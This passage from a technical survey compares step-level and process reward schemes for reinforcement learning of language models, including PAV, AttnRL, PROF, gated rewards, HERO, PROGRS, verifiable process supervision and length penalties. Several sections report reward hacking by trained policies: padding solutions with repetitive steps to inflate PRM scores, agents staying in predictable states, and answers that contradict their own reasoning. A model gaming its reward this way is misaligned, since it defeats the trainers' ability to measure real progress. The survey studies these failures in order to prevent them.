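Shaping can make a difference only if the trainer assigns credit step by step. One option is to credit a step with everything earned from there to the end, or $r_{\text{out}} - \Phi(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state before the step. B's first two steps then get −0.5 and −0.8, so they are still penalized for the later mistake. The other option is to credit each step only with the change in potential it produces, which gives them +0.3 and +0.1. If the potential is exactly the current policy's chance of success, both options produce the same average update as the outcome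 reward alone. The second is much less noisy because a step's credit doesn't depend on the steps that follow.

GRPO already does a little of this by accident. A and B begin with the same two steps, so the +1 on A's copy and the −1 on B's copy cancel, and the net update applies only to the last step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward in which every shared opening gets the mean outcome of the solutions that begin with it. The effect is limited by how much the solutions overlap, though, and long solutions to the same problem usually stop matching word for word early on.

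### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which no real training run reaches. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping thus changes where learning starts and the path it takes. When a language model's training stops after a few hundred updates, the model has not reached the optimum, so two runs with the same optimum can produce quite different models.

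The theorem also requires a potential that the policy can change only by moving to a different state. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on tasks including ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. At every step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and the extra reward was 0.1 times the change in the prediction's score. These rewards telescope, so they could shift an episode's total by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% while success fell to about zero, because the agents learned to stay in predictable situations.

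The potential here scored the agent's own predictions, so the theorem did not apply. But the normalisation caused most of the drop in success. Wang's trainer normalised individual steps instead of whole episodes, so the small telescoped total did not enter the calculation. In groups where every attempt failed, dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the weight of 0.1, just as it cancels the weight on PRM scores. Removing only that division returned success to the baseline level, though not measurably above it.

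Many other rewards that people describe as shaping don't have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other form can change the best policy unless one knows more about the task. The summed PRM scores in *Stop Summation* are one example. Another is the reward in *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains a model to reason about video and scores each step by how often continuations sampled from it succeed. This score is the chance of success, not the change in it, so a restatement halfway through A would score 0.9, the same as the step that raised the chance to that level.

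### Progress as measured by another model

Since progress under the current policy gives the same average update as the outcome reward, it can reduce noise but can't point training in a new direction. *Rewarding Progress* gets around this by measuring progress under a second model, the prover. The reward for a step is the prover's chance of finishing correctly after the step minus its chance before:

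$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, $a_h$ is step $h$, and $Q^\mu$ is the prover's chance of success once it takes over from there. A process advantage verifier, or PAV, is a model trained to predict this difference, so that nobody has to run the prover during reinforcement learning. To get its training data, the team sampled solutions from the prover and then several continuations from points along each one. The policy $\pi$ trains on the effective reward

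$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

where the first term comes from the outcome and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second.

The method credits each step with the prover's progress on that step only. If it also credited the step with progress on all later steps, the sum would telescope into the outcome reward minus a baseline, and the prover would add nothing new. The method therefore works only by giving up the theorem's guarantee, so it must rely on the outcome term to keep training the policy toward correct answers.

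How much credit a step gets depends on the strength of the prover. A single step barely changes the chances of a very weak prover, which almost always fails, or a very strong one, which almost always succeeds even after a useless step. One way to build provers of different strengths is to let the policy make $K$ attempts and keep the best, which succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, about twice the policy's own increase. With $K = 32$, it rises from 0.97 to nearly 1, so the step gets almost no credit.

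*Rewarding Progress* supports this with a bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of $A^\mu$ across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover and the policy rank those steps very differently. A prover can satisfy both conditions without being better than the policy. In reinforcement learning on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both. The policies overtook their provers within a few updates and kept improving.

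The PAV results, from October 2024, were among the first good results for step-level rewards in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to match the accuracy of outcome-only training. The PAV-trained 2-billion-parameter policy was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts, which fits the explanation that progress rewards preserve useful steps from failed solutions. Outcome-only training has improved a lot since then, so a 7-point gain over a 2024 baseline is weak evidence of what a PAV would add to a current recipe.

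### Estimating progress by sampling

A more direct approach is to estimate progress during training: stop a solution partway, sample several continuations from that point and count how many succeed. This needs no PRM, so there is no learned judge for the policy to fool. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, used it in a method called AttnRL. The policy first writes several complete solutions. AttnRL then picks steps to branch from and samples new continuations there, which turns each solution into a tree. With $V(s_k)$ for the share of correct answers among the completions that pass through step $k$, the step's advantage is

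$$A_k = \frac{\big[V(s_k) - V(s_1)\big] + \big[V(s_k) - V(p(s_k))\big]}{\sqrt{|L(s_k)|}}$$

where $s_1$ is the bare problem, $p(s_k)$ is the previous branching point and $|L(s_k)|$ is the number of completions. The formula comes from an earlier method, TreeRL. Its second bracket is progress since the last branch. The first is progress since the start, which brings back some of the problem with rewarding the level: a restatement inserted before A's last step would have 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 in the first bracket and 0 in the second.

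What AttnRL adds is mainly a better choice of where to sample. It branches at steps that later parts of the solution attend to heavily, since these tend to be planning or checking steps, and it spends more samples on hard problems. The team started from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | TreeRL | AttnRL |
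|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.7 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 66.0 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 68.7 |

TreeRL assigns credit by progress and barely beats GRPO, and on the smaller model it took 25% longer than GRPO to train. AttnRL took 16% longer than GRPO. Its gains seem to come mostly from where it samples and on which problems, so they are weak evidence that progress rewards themselves help.

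In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed a progress reward by cutting each solution at five fixed positions, sampling four continuations from each cut and crediting each segment with the change in the success rate. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with this reward beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but 91% of the generated tokens went into continuations. With an equal token budget, training with the progress reward completed 50 updates, compared with 584 for outcome-only GRPO, and ended 14.3 points lower.

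Comparing at equal tokens overstates the difference somewhat, because sampling continuations in bulk is faster than training on them. At equal training time, the deficit was 7.8 points, and using one continuation per cut reduced it to 2.2. In another study with longer solutions, four variants each got as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget, and none beat GRPO. Singh and colleagues also replaced the continuations with a small model that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. One version led GRPO by 0.7 points at equal tokens but trailed by the same amount at equal time.

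These small models wrote at most 768 tokens per solution. AttnRL trained on solutions of up to 8,192 tokens, where finding the step that went wrong is harder and more valuable, so progress rewards might do better there. Still, any claim that they speed up learning "per update" should also state how much compute each update used.

### Estimating progress from probabilities

A cheaper way to measure progress is to look at the probabilities that a model assigns, without sampling any continuations. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* trains a model to predict the chance of success from each partial solution and compares its predictions before and after each token. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, instead derived a process reward from the usual objective of maximising reward with a KL penalty. In a later version of the paper, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the key identity is

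$$r_t - r_{t-1} = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under that objective, $a_t$ is token $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $r_t$ is the value of the solution so far. With a right-or-wrong reward, $r_t$ rises and falls with the reference model's chance of finishing correctly, so the reference model is in effect the prover. The best policy therefore favours a token, relative to the reference model, exactly to the extent that the token makes progress.

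The policy in training isn't $\pi^*$, however, so its own log-ratios don't measure progress reliably. The method computes the normal GRPO advantage and then subtracts, for each token, $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. This penalises a token for the drift that follows it, which makes it closer to a KL penalty than to a progress reward. Results were mixed. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 61.8% with the ordinary KL penalty. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 66.6%, against 68.3% with the ordinary penalty. When Yao and colleagues put the KL term into the reward before GRPO's normalisation, training collapsed at all three model sizes they tried.

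Information gain measures how much a step raises the model's confidence in the known right answer. For models that search for documents, *IG-Search* (2026) compares the confidence after reading the retrieved documents with the confidence after reading random ones, so a query earns credit only if its results were useful. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) instead measures the drop in the model's uncertainty, and proves that the drops at each step add up to the total drop from start to finish. But a model can become certain of a wrong answer, so lower uncertainty isn't necessarily progress.

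*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary reasoning steps. After step $k$, it computes $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to the right answer. The step's marginal information gain is the amount by which this exceeds the previous record:

$$g_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = \max(h_{k-1}, \ell_k)$$

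with $h_0 = \ell_0$, the value before any reasoning. Keeping the record stops the policy from lowering its confidence and then collecting a reward for raising it again. Restatements earn nothing unless they set a new record.

The method computes gains step by step, but then adds them up and normalises the totals within the group, so every reasoning token in a solution gets the same advantage. The total telescopes to the highest value reached minus $\ell_0$. Since $\ell_0$ is the same for every solution to a problem, this reward ranks solutions by peak confidence in the right answer. B would get nearly as much of it as A, because B's slip comes after the peak and doesn't reduce the total. C would do about as well as A, and so would a solution that guessed 1/4 in its first line. A separate outcome term has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

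With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method scored 73.0% on the SCQ5K-EN benchmark, compared with 62.0% for GRPO and 64.0% for the untrained model. It also scored 13.3% on AIME 2025, or four problems out of 30. Part of the gain comes from a third term, absent from the GRPO baseline, that trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions. Without that term, the AIME score fell to zero, while accuracy on MATH fell only from 61.4% to 60.8%.

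## Counting step scores only when the answer agrees

If a scheme adds step scores to the outcome reward, a policy can raise its reward on problems it never solves. A trainer can limit this by making the use of step scores depend on the final answer. Gating adds step scores to the reward only when the outcome meets some condition, usually that the answer is right. Filtering uses them only to choose which solutions the policy trains on, and those solutions earn just the outcome reward.

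With the mean as the aggregate, a gated reward is

$$R(y) = r_{\text{out}}(y) + w \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{out}}(y) = 1] \cdot \mathrm{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 0.8, the solutions to 16/64 earn 1.72 for A, 1.37 for C, and 0 for B and D. D's restatements are now worthless, and A beats C. But the GRPO advantages are +1.21 for A, +0.77 for C and −0.99 for the other two, so training still reinforces C. It even does so a little more than the ungated mean did (+0.62), because taking the step scores away from B and D lowers the average that C is compared with. C's advantage turns negative only when the group's average reward is above 1.37, which takes at least four solutions like A for every wrong one. In a group of just A and C, A gets +1 and C gets −1.

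Suppose the trainer filters the solutions, keeping one right and one wrong. A's mean step score is 0.9 and C's is 0.47, so the trainer keeps A and discards C. Training then neither rewards nor penalises striking out the sixes.

### How PROF chooses its samples

PROF, short for process consistency filter, comes from Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*. For each problem the policy writes $n$ solutions, and the trainer keeps $m$ of them for the update. The main experiments used $n = 8$ and $m = 4$. The selection goes as follows:

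1. An answer checker marks each solution right or wrong, and a PRM scores every step.
2. The trainer averages each solution's step scores to see how well they agree with the mark. It subtracts 10 if the solution has only one step or at least 30, which sends a right solution of that kind to the bottom of the ranking.
3. It ranks the right and wrong solutions separately.
4. It decides how many of each to keep, $k_+$ and $k_-$, so that they add up to $m$ and are as close to equal as the group allows.
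5. It keeps the $k_+$ right solutions with the highest averages. In the version called PROF-BOTH, it also keeps the $k_-$ wrong solutions with the lowest averages. PROF-POS picks the wrong ones at random.

Ordinary GRPO then runs on the kept solutions, with the outcome reward only. (The published pseudocode flips the sign of the average for wrong solutions and then keeps the lowest values, which would select the opposite ones. The text is clear that the wrong solutions to keep are those with weak steps.)

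The separate rankings matter because wrong solutions often contain several good steps. When Ye and colleagues ranked all solutions together, the filter removed too many wrong ones, and this variant had the lowest accuracy of those they compared. An even split between correct and wrong solutions maximizes the variance of the outcome rewards, which gives GRPO the most to learn from.

The balancing rule also limits what the filter can do. With eight solutions and four places, the trainer can discard a right solution only if the policy wrote at least three right ones. If C were the only right solution among the eight, it would stay, and its advantage would be about +1.7. So PROF can't remove a lucky solution on the hardest problems, where such a solution gets the strongest reinforcement. PROF also has no effect when all eight solutions are right, since the four that remain have equal rewards.

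Padding also still has a small benefit. Of the two wrong solutions, PROF-BOTH would keep B, which averages 0.67, and drop D, whose restatements raise its average to 0.81. D gets no reward for being dropped, but it avoids a penalty.

### Filtering compared with blending

To see how common solutions like C are, Ye and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the solutions with correct answers. Dropping the half of these solutions with the lowest PRM averages removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. This is a modest gain over dropping half at random, which would remove about 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

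The accuracy results are better evidence for the method. The comparison included a blend, which added the mean step score to the outcome reward at a weight of 0.8. The figures are averages over five maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem:

| Starting model | Outcome only | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
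| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blend did worse than the outcome reward alone on all three models. On the 7B model, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fell quickly towards zero while its solutions kept getting longer. The policy had learned to write wordy, repetitive steps that raised the average score. This is the weakness D exploits when the aggregate is a mean.

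Filtering was more fragile on LLaMA, where the PRM came from the Qwen family and had learned mostly from Qwen-style solutions. PROF-BOTH fell below outcome-only training, and only PROF-POS, which ignores the PRM's scores for wrong solutions, beat it. Within the Qwen family, the choice of PRM mattered much less. With the small Skywork PRM, PROF-POS averaged 51.0 and PROF-BOTH 50.5 on the 7B model. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited both this PRM and the Qwen one when the score was the reward, so a PRM that is unsafe to use as a reward can still be useful for choosing samples.

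Filtering still leaves some pressure on the PRM. Keeping the best two of many solutions favours those the PRM overrates, and the effect grows with the number to choose from. When Ye and colleagues kept four solutions and raised the number sampled from 4 to 16, accuracy rose and then fell. With PROF-POS, the decline began later, after 12 samples.

They also tried other ways of aggregating the scores on the 7B model. Selecting by the mean averaged 51.7, compared with 50.9 for the minimum and 50.6 for the sum. The minimum worked well against padding when scores were part of the reward, but here one badly judged step can eliminate a sound solution. Selecting by the number of steps alone gave 47.6, so the PRM contributes more than a preference for a certain length.

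PROF had only a small effect on reasoning after training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 8% of the right answers on test problems to have flawed reasoning after outcome-only training and 6% after PROF. The earlier figure of 26% came from different problems, so it isn't directly comparable, but outcome-only training seems to have removed most of the flaws by itself, as we would expect from the averaging argument. A two-point drop, as judged by a language model, is weak evidence that filtering makes reasoning much sounder.

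### The cost of sampling more solutions

PROF generates and scores solutions that it then discards. Suppose generating a solution takes one unit of compute, scoring it takes another, and training on it takes three, which is roughly how Ye and colleagues count. Outcome-only GRPO with four solutions then takes 16 units per problem, while PROF takes 28, or 75% more, if it generates eight solutions and keeps four for training. In practice, generation is often slower than this count suggests because the model writes one token at a time.

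The table above therefore gives PROF a larger budget than the other methods. Two other tests address this. In the first, PROF and GRPO both generated 16 solutions per problem, but PROF trained on only eight of them, so it used slightly less compute by the same count (56 units against 64). Its accuracy was still almost two points higher. In the second, the filter chose its solutions at random, and accuracy was only slightly better than with GRPO, so the extra samples alone don't explain the gain.

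The extra samples explain more of the improvement in another algorithm, RAFT++, which trains only on right answers. Its average was 35.3 with four samples per problem, 37.8 with eight, and 39.3 when PROF picked four out of eight, so more than half of the improvement came from doubling the samples.

### Gates that compare right answers

A gate needs no extra solutions, but it still has to score the correct ones. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a gate for code generation called Consistency-Gated GRPO, formerly Posterior-GRPO. A program earns one point for the correct format and one for passing all its tests. It also earns a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning that came before the code, but only if it passes.

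That score covers the reasoning as a whole. To train the judge, the team had a language model write reasoning for coding problems, then improve it in some versions and degrade it in others, for example by inserting a factual error or a gap in the logic. The judge learned to prefer the better version in each pair. These pairs give it more direct information about reasoning than labels based on final answers would.

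Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% accuracy across several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with the outcome reward and 58.5% with the gated reward. The gated model also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, so longer outputs don't explain its higher accuracy. When Fan and colleagues removed the gate and added the step score for every program, the score approached 1.0 within 50 training steps while accuracy stalled. A softer gate, which multiplied the step score by the share of tests passed, did better than plain addition but worse than the strict gate.

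It is less clear whether better reasoning caused the gain. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the judge picked the sound one only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the benefit may come from groups in which every program passes. Outcome-only GRPO gets no training signal from these groups, but a gated reward still varies within them.

In such groups the weight on the process score cancels, as it does in an additive blend, so the judge alone determines the update. A gate avoids this when every solution is wrong, but the policy can still exploit the judge as long as its final answers are correct. If C added 27 accurate restatements scored at 0.95 each, its mean step score would overtake A's. The late collapse in *Stop Summation* began with solutions of this kind.

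*PAPO* (2026) normalises the outcome and process signals separately, then adds the two advantages. It computes the usual outcome advantage over the whole group, but normalises the process scores, which come from a model applying a written rubric, over only the solutions with right answers. If the mean step scores are the process signal, A gets +1 for both outcome and process, while C gets +1 for outcome and −1 for process. The totals are +2 for A, −1 for B and D, and 0 for C, so training no longer reinforces C.

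The drawback is that normalising exaggerates small differences between scores. With two correct solutions, the process advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.47 or 0.90 and 0.89. The judge also has more influence on easier problems. If seven of eight solutions are correct, each of the seven gets an outcome advantage of only +0.38, so a process score slightly below average can make its total negative. This may be what a trainer wants for problems the model already usually solves, but the judge must reliably distinguish good correct solutions from mediocre ones.

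### Good steps in failed attempts

One objection to gating is that it discards the good parts of a failed attempt. B's first two steps are as sound as A's, yet B gets the same score of 0 as D. Fan and colleagues noticed the same problem in code, where a well-reasoned program can fail because of a missing import.

The loss is greatest when every attempt fails, because the gated reward is then 0 for the whole group. *VeriGate* reports that after one pass of outcome-only training, small Qwen models failed every attempt on about 40% of the problems in MATH and 78% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

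Defenders of gating can reply that step scores are least reliable on these attempts. A high score on a failed solution means either that the PRM missed a mistake or that the mistake was small, and the score doesn't show which. The stalled run without a gate in *ReCode* supports this reply. The loss is also smaller when some attempts succeed. If A is in the group, its positive advantage offsets B's penalty on the two steps they share.

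But there is direct evidence that scores on wrong solutions can help. It comes from HERO, a method by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. A reward model gives each solution one score for the whole text, so this is not step scoring in the strict sense, but the way of combining the signals would work with averaged step scores too. HERO rescales the scores separately among the right and the wrong solutions:

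$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta u & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest among solutions with the same mark. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, wrong solutions earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong solution always earns less than a right one, whatever their scores.

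Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 62.0 with HERO, 58.3 with the answer checker alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. They then switched the graded scores on and off for each set of solutions:

| Graded scores for | Easily checked benchmarks | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
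| Right solutions only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Wrong solutions only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

A strict gate grades only the right solutions, which helped less than grading only the wrong ones. Answer-checker mistakes could explain some of this difference. On problems with awkward answer formats, the best rule-based checker in the study accepted only 68% of right answers, so a high score on a "wrong" solution may mean the solution was right. That explanation is weaker here because the training problems had answers that are easy to check.

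The results from *ReCode* and HERO are compatible if the size of the bonus is what matters. In the ungated *ReCode* run, a failing program could earn up to 1 for its reasoning, as much as another program earned for passing the tests. In HERO, a wrong solution could score at most 0.1 higher than another wrong one. This small range keeps right solutions ranked above wrong ones, but it offers less protection when all the solutions are wrong, because GRPO's normalisation scales the differences back up.

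Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this rescaling. Their method, PROGRS, computes the outcome advantage first and then adds a weighted process score without normalising again. Right solutions keep their raw process scores. For wrong ones, it subtracts the average process score of the wrong solutions in the group:

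$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S_j : j \text{ wrong})$$

Wrong solutions therefore get no bonus on average, but the better ones still rank above the worse ones. In one example, a model wrongly assumed that four variables were equal and argued fluently from there. The solution's process score was 0.736 and the wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093.

With eight samples per problem, PROGRS brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training with 16 samples. Without the subtraction, it reached only 67.8%. On a 7B model, PROGRS scored higher than an outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5% versus 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% versus 66.0%).

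Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if the subtraction applied to every solution, but it applies only to wrong ones and so penalizes them for being wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from a stronger outcome signal. They also found that simple PRM filtering did badly, at 63.0% on MATH-500 with four samples, but that filter discarded solutions from an already small group, so the result is weak evidence about PROF.

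The next table gives the advantages each method would assign to the four solutions. It uses mean step scores in place of each method's own judge, and a weight of 0.8 where a method needs one.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ungated mean | +1.32 | −1.08 | +0.62 | −0.85 |
| Gate on right answers | +1.21 | −0.99 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| PAPO | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
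| HERO | +1.09 | −1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| PROGRS | +1.72 | −1.06 | +1.37 | −0.94 |
| PROF-BOTH | +1 | −1 | dropped | dropped |

How well partial credit for failed attempts works depends on how the method aggregates their step scores. HERO and PROGRS are meant to give partial credit to attempts like B, but here they both prefer D, because its padding raises its mean. Without the padding, D's mean would be 0.47 and B would rank above it. PROGRS also penalizes step scores that fluctuate, which would increase D's lead, since B's scores drop suddenly and D's stay steady through its long run of restatements.

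*VeriGate* reverses the gate. It uses the PRM's step scores only when every solution in the group is wrong and otherwise runs plain GRPO, so the step scores never override the answer checker. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 accuracy was 41.6% with this gate, 39.8% with outcome-only GRPO and 34.0% with step scores on every problem. Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only variant, scored higher than all three, at 44.4%. On a 7B model, the gate's gains over GRPO ranged from 0 to 3.6 points.

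The method credits each step with the sum of all scores from that step to the end, so padding is still rewarded in groups where the method relies on the PRM. In a group of only B and D, D's subtraction of 10 from top and bottom would get an advantage of about +1.2, while all three of B's steps would get negative advantages. *VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change if the policy finds a trick that raises every summed score in a group equally, but padding one solution doesn't raise them all equally.

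### Claims that a fixed rule can check

Gates and filters guard against a judge that might be wrong. Verifiable process supervision (VPS) instead scores steps with fixed rules and adds those scores directly to the outcome reward. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VPS mainly on chess. They first trained models to write their analysis in a format where particular claims, such as which piece a move captures or how likely it is to win, appear in predictable places. A program could then extract each claim and check it against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

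The process reward is a weighted average of the scores for each kind of claim, so writing more text doesn't raise the maximum. During training, the trainer keeps a running average of how well the model does on each kind and shifts weight towards those with the most room for improvement. Otherwise the model could collect most of its reward from easy claims, such as whether a move gives check, and neglect the harder ones.

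Kim and colleagues compared VPS with outcome-only GRPO from the same starting point. In chess, consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move its own analysis rated highest. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it is the share of answers that match the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Model and task | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, VPS | Consistency before RL | Consistency, outcome only | Consistency, VPS |
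|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.961 | 0.721 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | 0.541 | 0.545 | 0.978 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.821 | 0.621 | 0.889 |

After outcome-only training, the Llama model chose good moves far more often than before, but it contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can produce answers that don't follow from the reasoning. VPS prevented these contradictions without reducing accuracy, and it raised the share of correct arithmetic claims on GSM8K from 0.658 to 0.905.

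VPS trains on many of the things these measures count, so large gains on them are expected. In a less circular test, three language models judged the chess analysis. At matched accuracy, they gave Qwen3-8B an average of 3.4 out of 5 after VPS and 2.6 after outcome-only training, although the outcome-only model in that test had not learned the required format. Accuracy barely changed in any of the comparisons, so VPS improved the traces rather than the answers.

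Fixed rules also check only what someone has written a rule for. In the fraction example, an arithmetic checker would catch B, which claims that 16/64 equals 4/1, and D, which claims that it equals 6/54. It would pass C because 16/64 does equal 1/4, even though striking out the sixes is an invalid way to get there.

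## Penalties on how the reasoning is written

A penalty scheme doesn't check whether the steps of a solution are right. It keeps the outcome reward and charges a cost for some feature of the reasoning trace, such as its length:

$$R(y) = r_{\text{out}}(y) - \lambda\, c(z)$$

Here $z$ is the trace inside the solution $y$, $c(z)$ measures the feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 1, every right answer still gets a higher reward than every wrong one. A bonus can be equivalent to a penalty. Rewarding the share of words in the intended language is the same as giving every solution 1 and subtracting the share in other languages, and the constant has no effect in GRPO.

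Some penalties apply to the form of the reasoning, such as its length, format, repetition or mixing of languages. A program can usually measure these by counting. Other penalties apply to what the reasoning says, and usually need a model as the judge. Trainers penalize form to change the text itself, but they usually penalize content to change what the model does, using the text only as evidence of that behavior.

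### Length

A right answer earns the same outcome reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, although the longer trace costs far more to generate. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge right answers for their length and leave wrong ones at zero:

$$R(y) = r_{\text{out}}(y)\left[1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)\right]$$

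The mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct answers to the same problem, so long solutions aren't penalized more just because the problem is hard. Since $\sigma$ never exceeds 1, the penalty is at most $\alpha$, which is below 1.

Suppose A and B each take 60 tokens, C takes 40 because striking out digits is quick, and D takes 150. The two correct answers, A and C, have a mean length of 50 tokens and a standard deviation of 10. With $\alpha = 0.2$, A earns $1 - 0.2\,\sigma(1) = 0.85$ and C earns $1 - 0.2\,\sigma(-1) = 0.95$.

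| Solution | Tokens | Reward | GRPO advantage | Reward minus the others' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 60 | 0.85 | +0.89 | +0.54 |
| B: sound until a last slip, wrong | 60 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| C: flawed, right by luck | 40 | 0.95 | +1.10 | +0.66 |
| D: flawed, padded, wrong | 150 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.60 |

The penalty makes C the highest-scoring solution in the group. It doesn't distinguish a concise argument from an invalid shortcut, so it worsens the outcome reward's problem of crediting answers that are correct by luck. D's padding doesn't lower its score further because D is already wrong.

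Arora and Zanette used the advantage in the last column, without dividing by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel $\alpha$, just as it cancels the weight on PRM scores. In a group of only A and C, GRPO would give C +1 and A −1 even with a tiny penalty, while the unnormalised advantages are +0.09 and −0.09. When they tried the normalised version, solutions quickly became shorter and accuracy fell sharply.

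Without it, the method worked well on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, after only 100 training steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the 7-billion-parameter model's average solution on MATH-500 went from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, with a 1% loss of accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.2$, its solutions to AIME 2024 problems went from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 with a 2% loss, which is less than one of the 30 problems. Some of this shortening also occurred in a run with no penalty ($\alpha = 0$). Compared with that run, the penalty saved 22% of tokens on AIME and 77% on grade-school problems, so it cut a larger share of tokens where long reasoning was least useful. The highest setting, 0.4, shortened solutions so fast that accuracy fell more.

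Arora and Zanette also prove that the best policy under this reward is perfectly accurate, because any right answer earns a higher reward than any wrong one. The proof assumes a model that can represent every possible policy, so it gives little assurance about a real model partway through training.

Extending the length penalty to wrong answers would penalise D's padding, but it could also teach the model to give up early on hard problems. On a problem that the model always gets wrong, the shortest failure would earn the highest reward, and GRPO would scale that difference up to full strength. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites experiments with a method called Short-RL in which penalising only right answers for length improved stability. The paper describes the reason as an open question, but the incentive to give up early seems a likely part of it.

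*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes three ways to control the pressure towards shorter reasoning. One method caps the bonus for short correct answers so that length doesn't collapse early in training. Another adjusts the length penalty as accuracy changes. A third puts a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it.

The simplest design is a hard limit that gives no reward to solutions exceeding it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, cut solution length by over 70% this way, with better accuracy than earlier length-penalty methods. They attribute the usual loss of accuracy to poor reinforcement learning rather than to crude penalties. One of their changes was to normalise rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, which should avoid the cancellation that Arora and Zanette found. A fixed limit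 also stops favouring shorter solutions once they all fit within it, whereas a penalty relative to the group's mean continues to favour them because some right answers are always longer than others.

### Format and language

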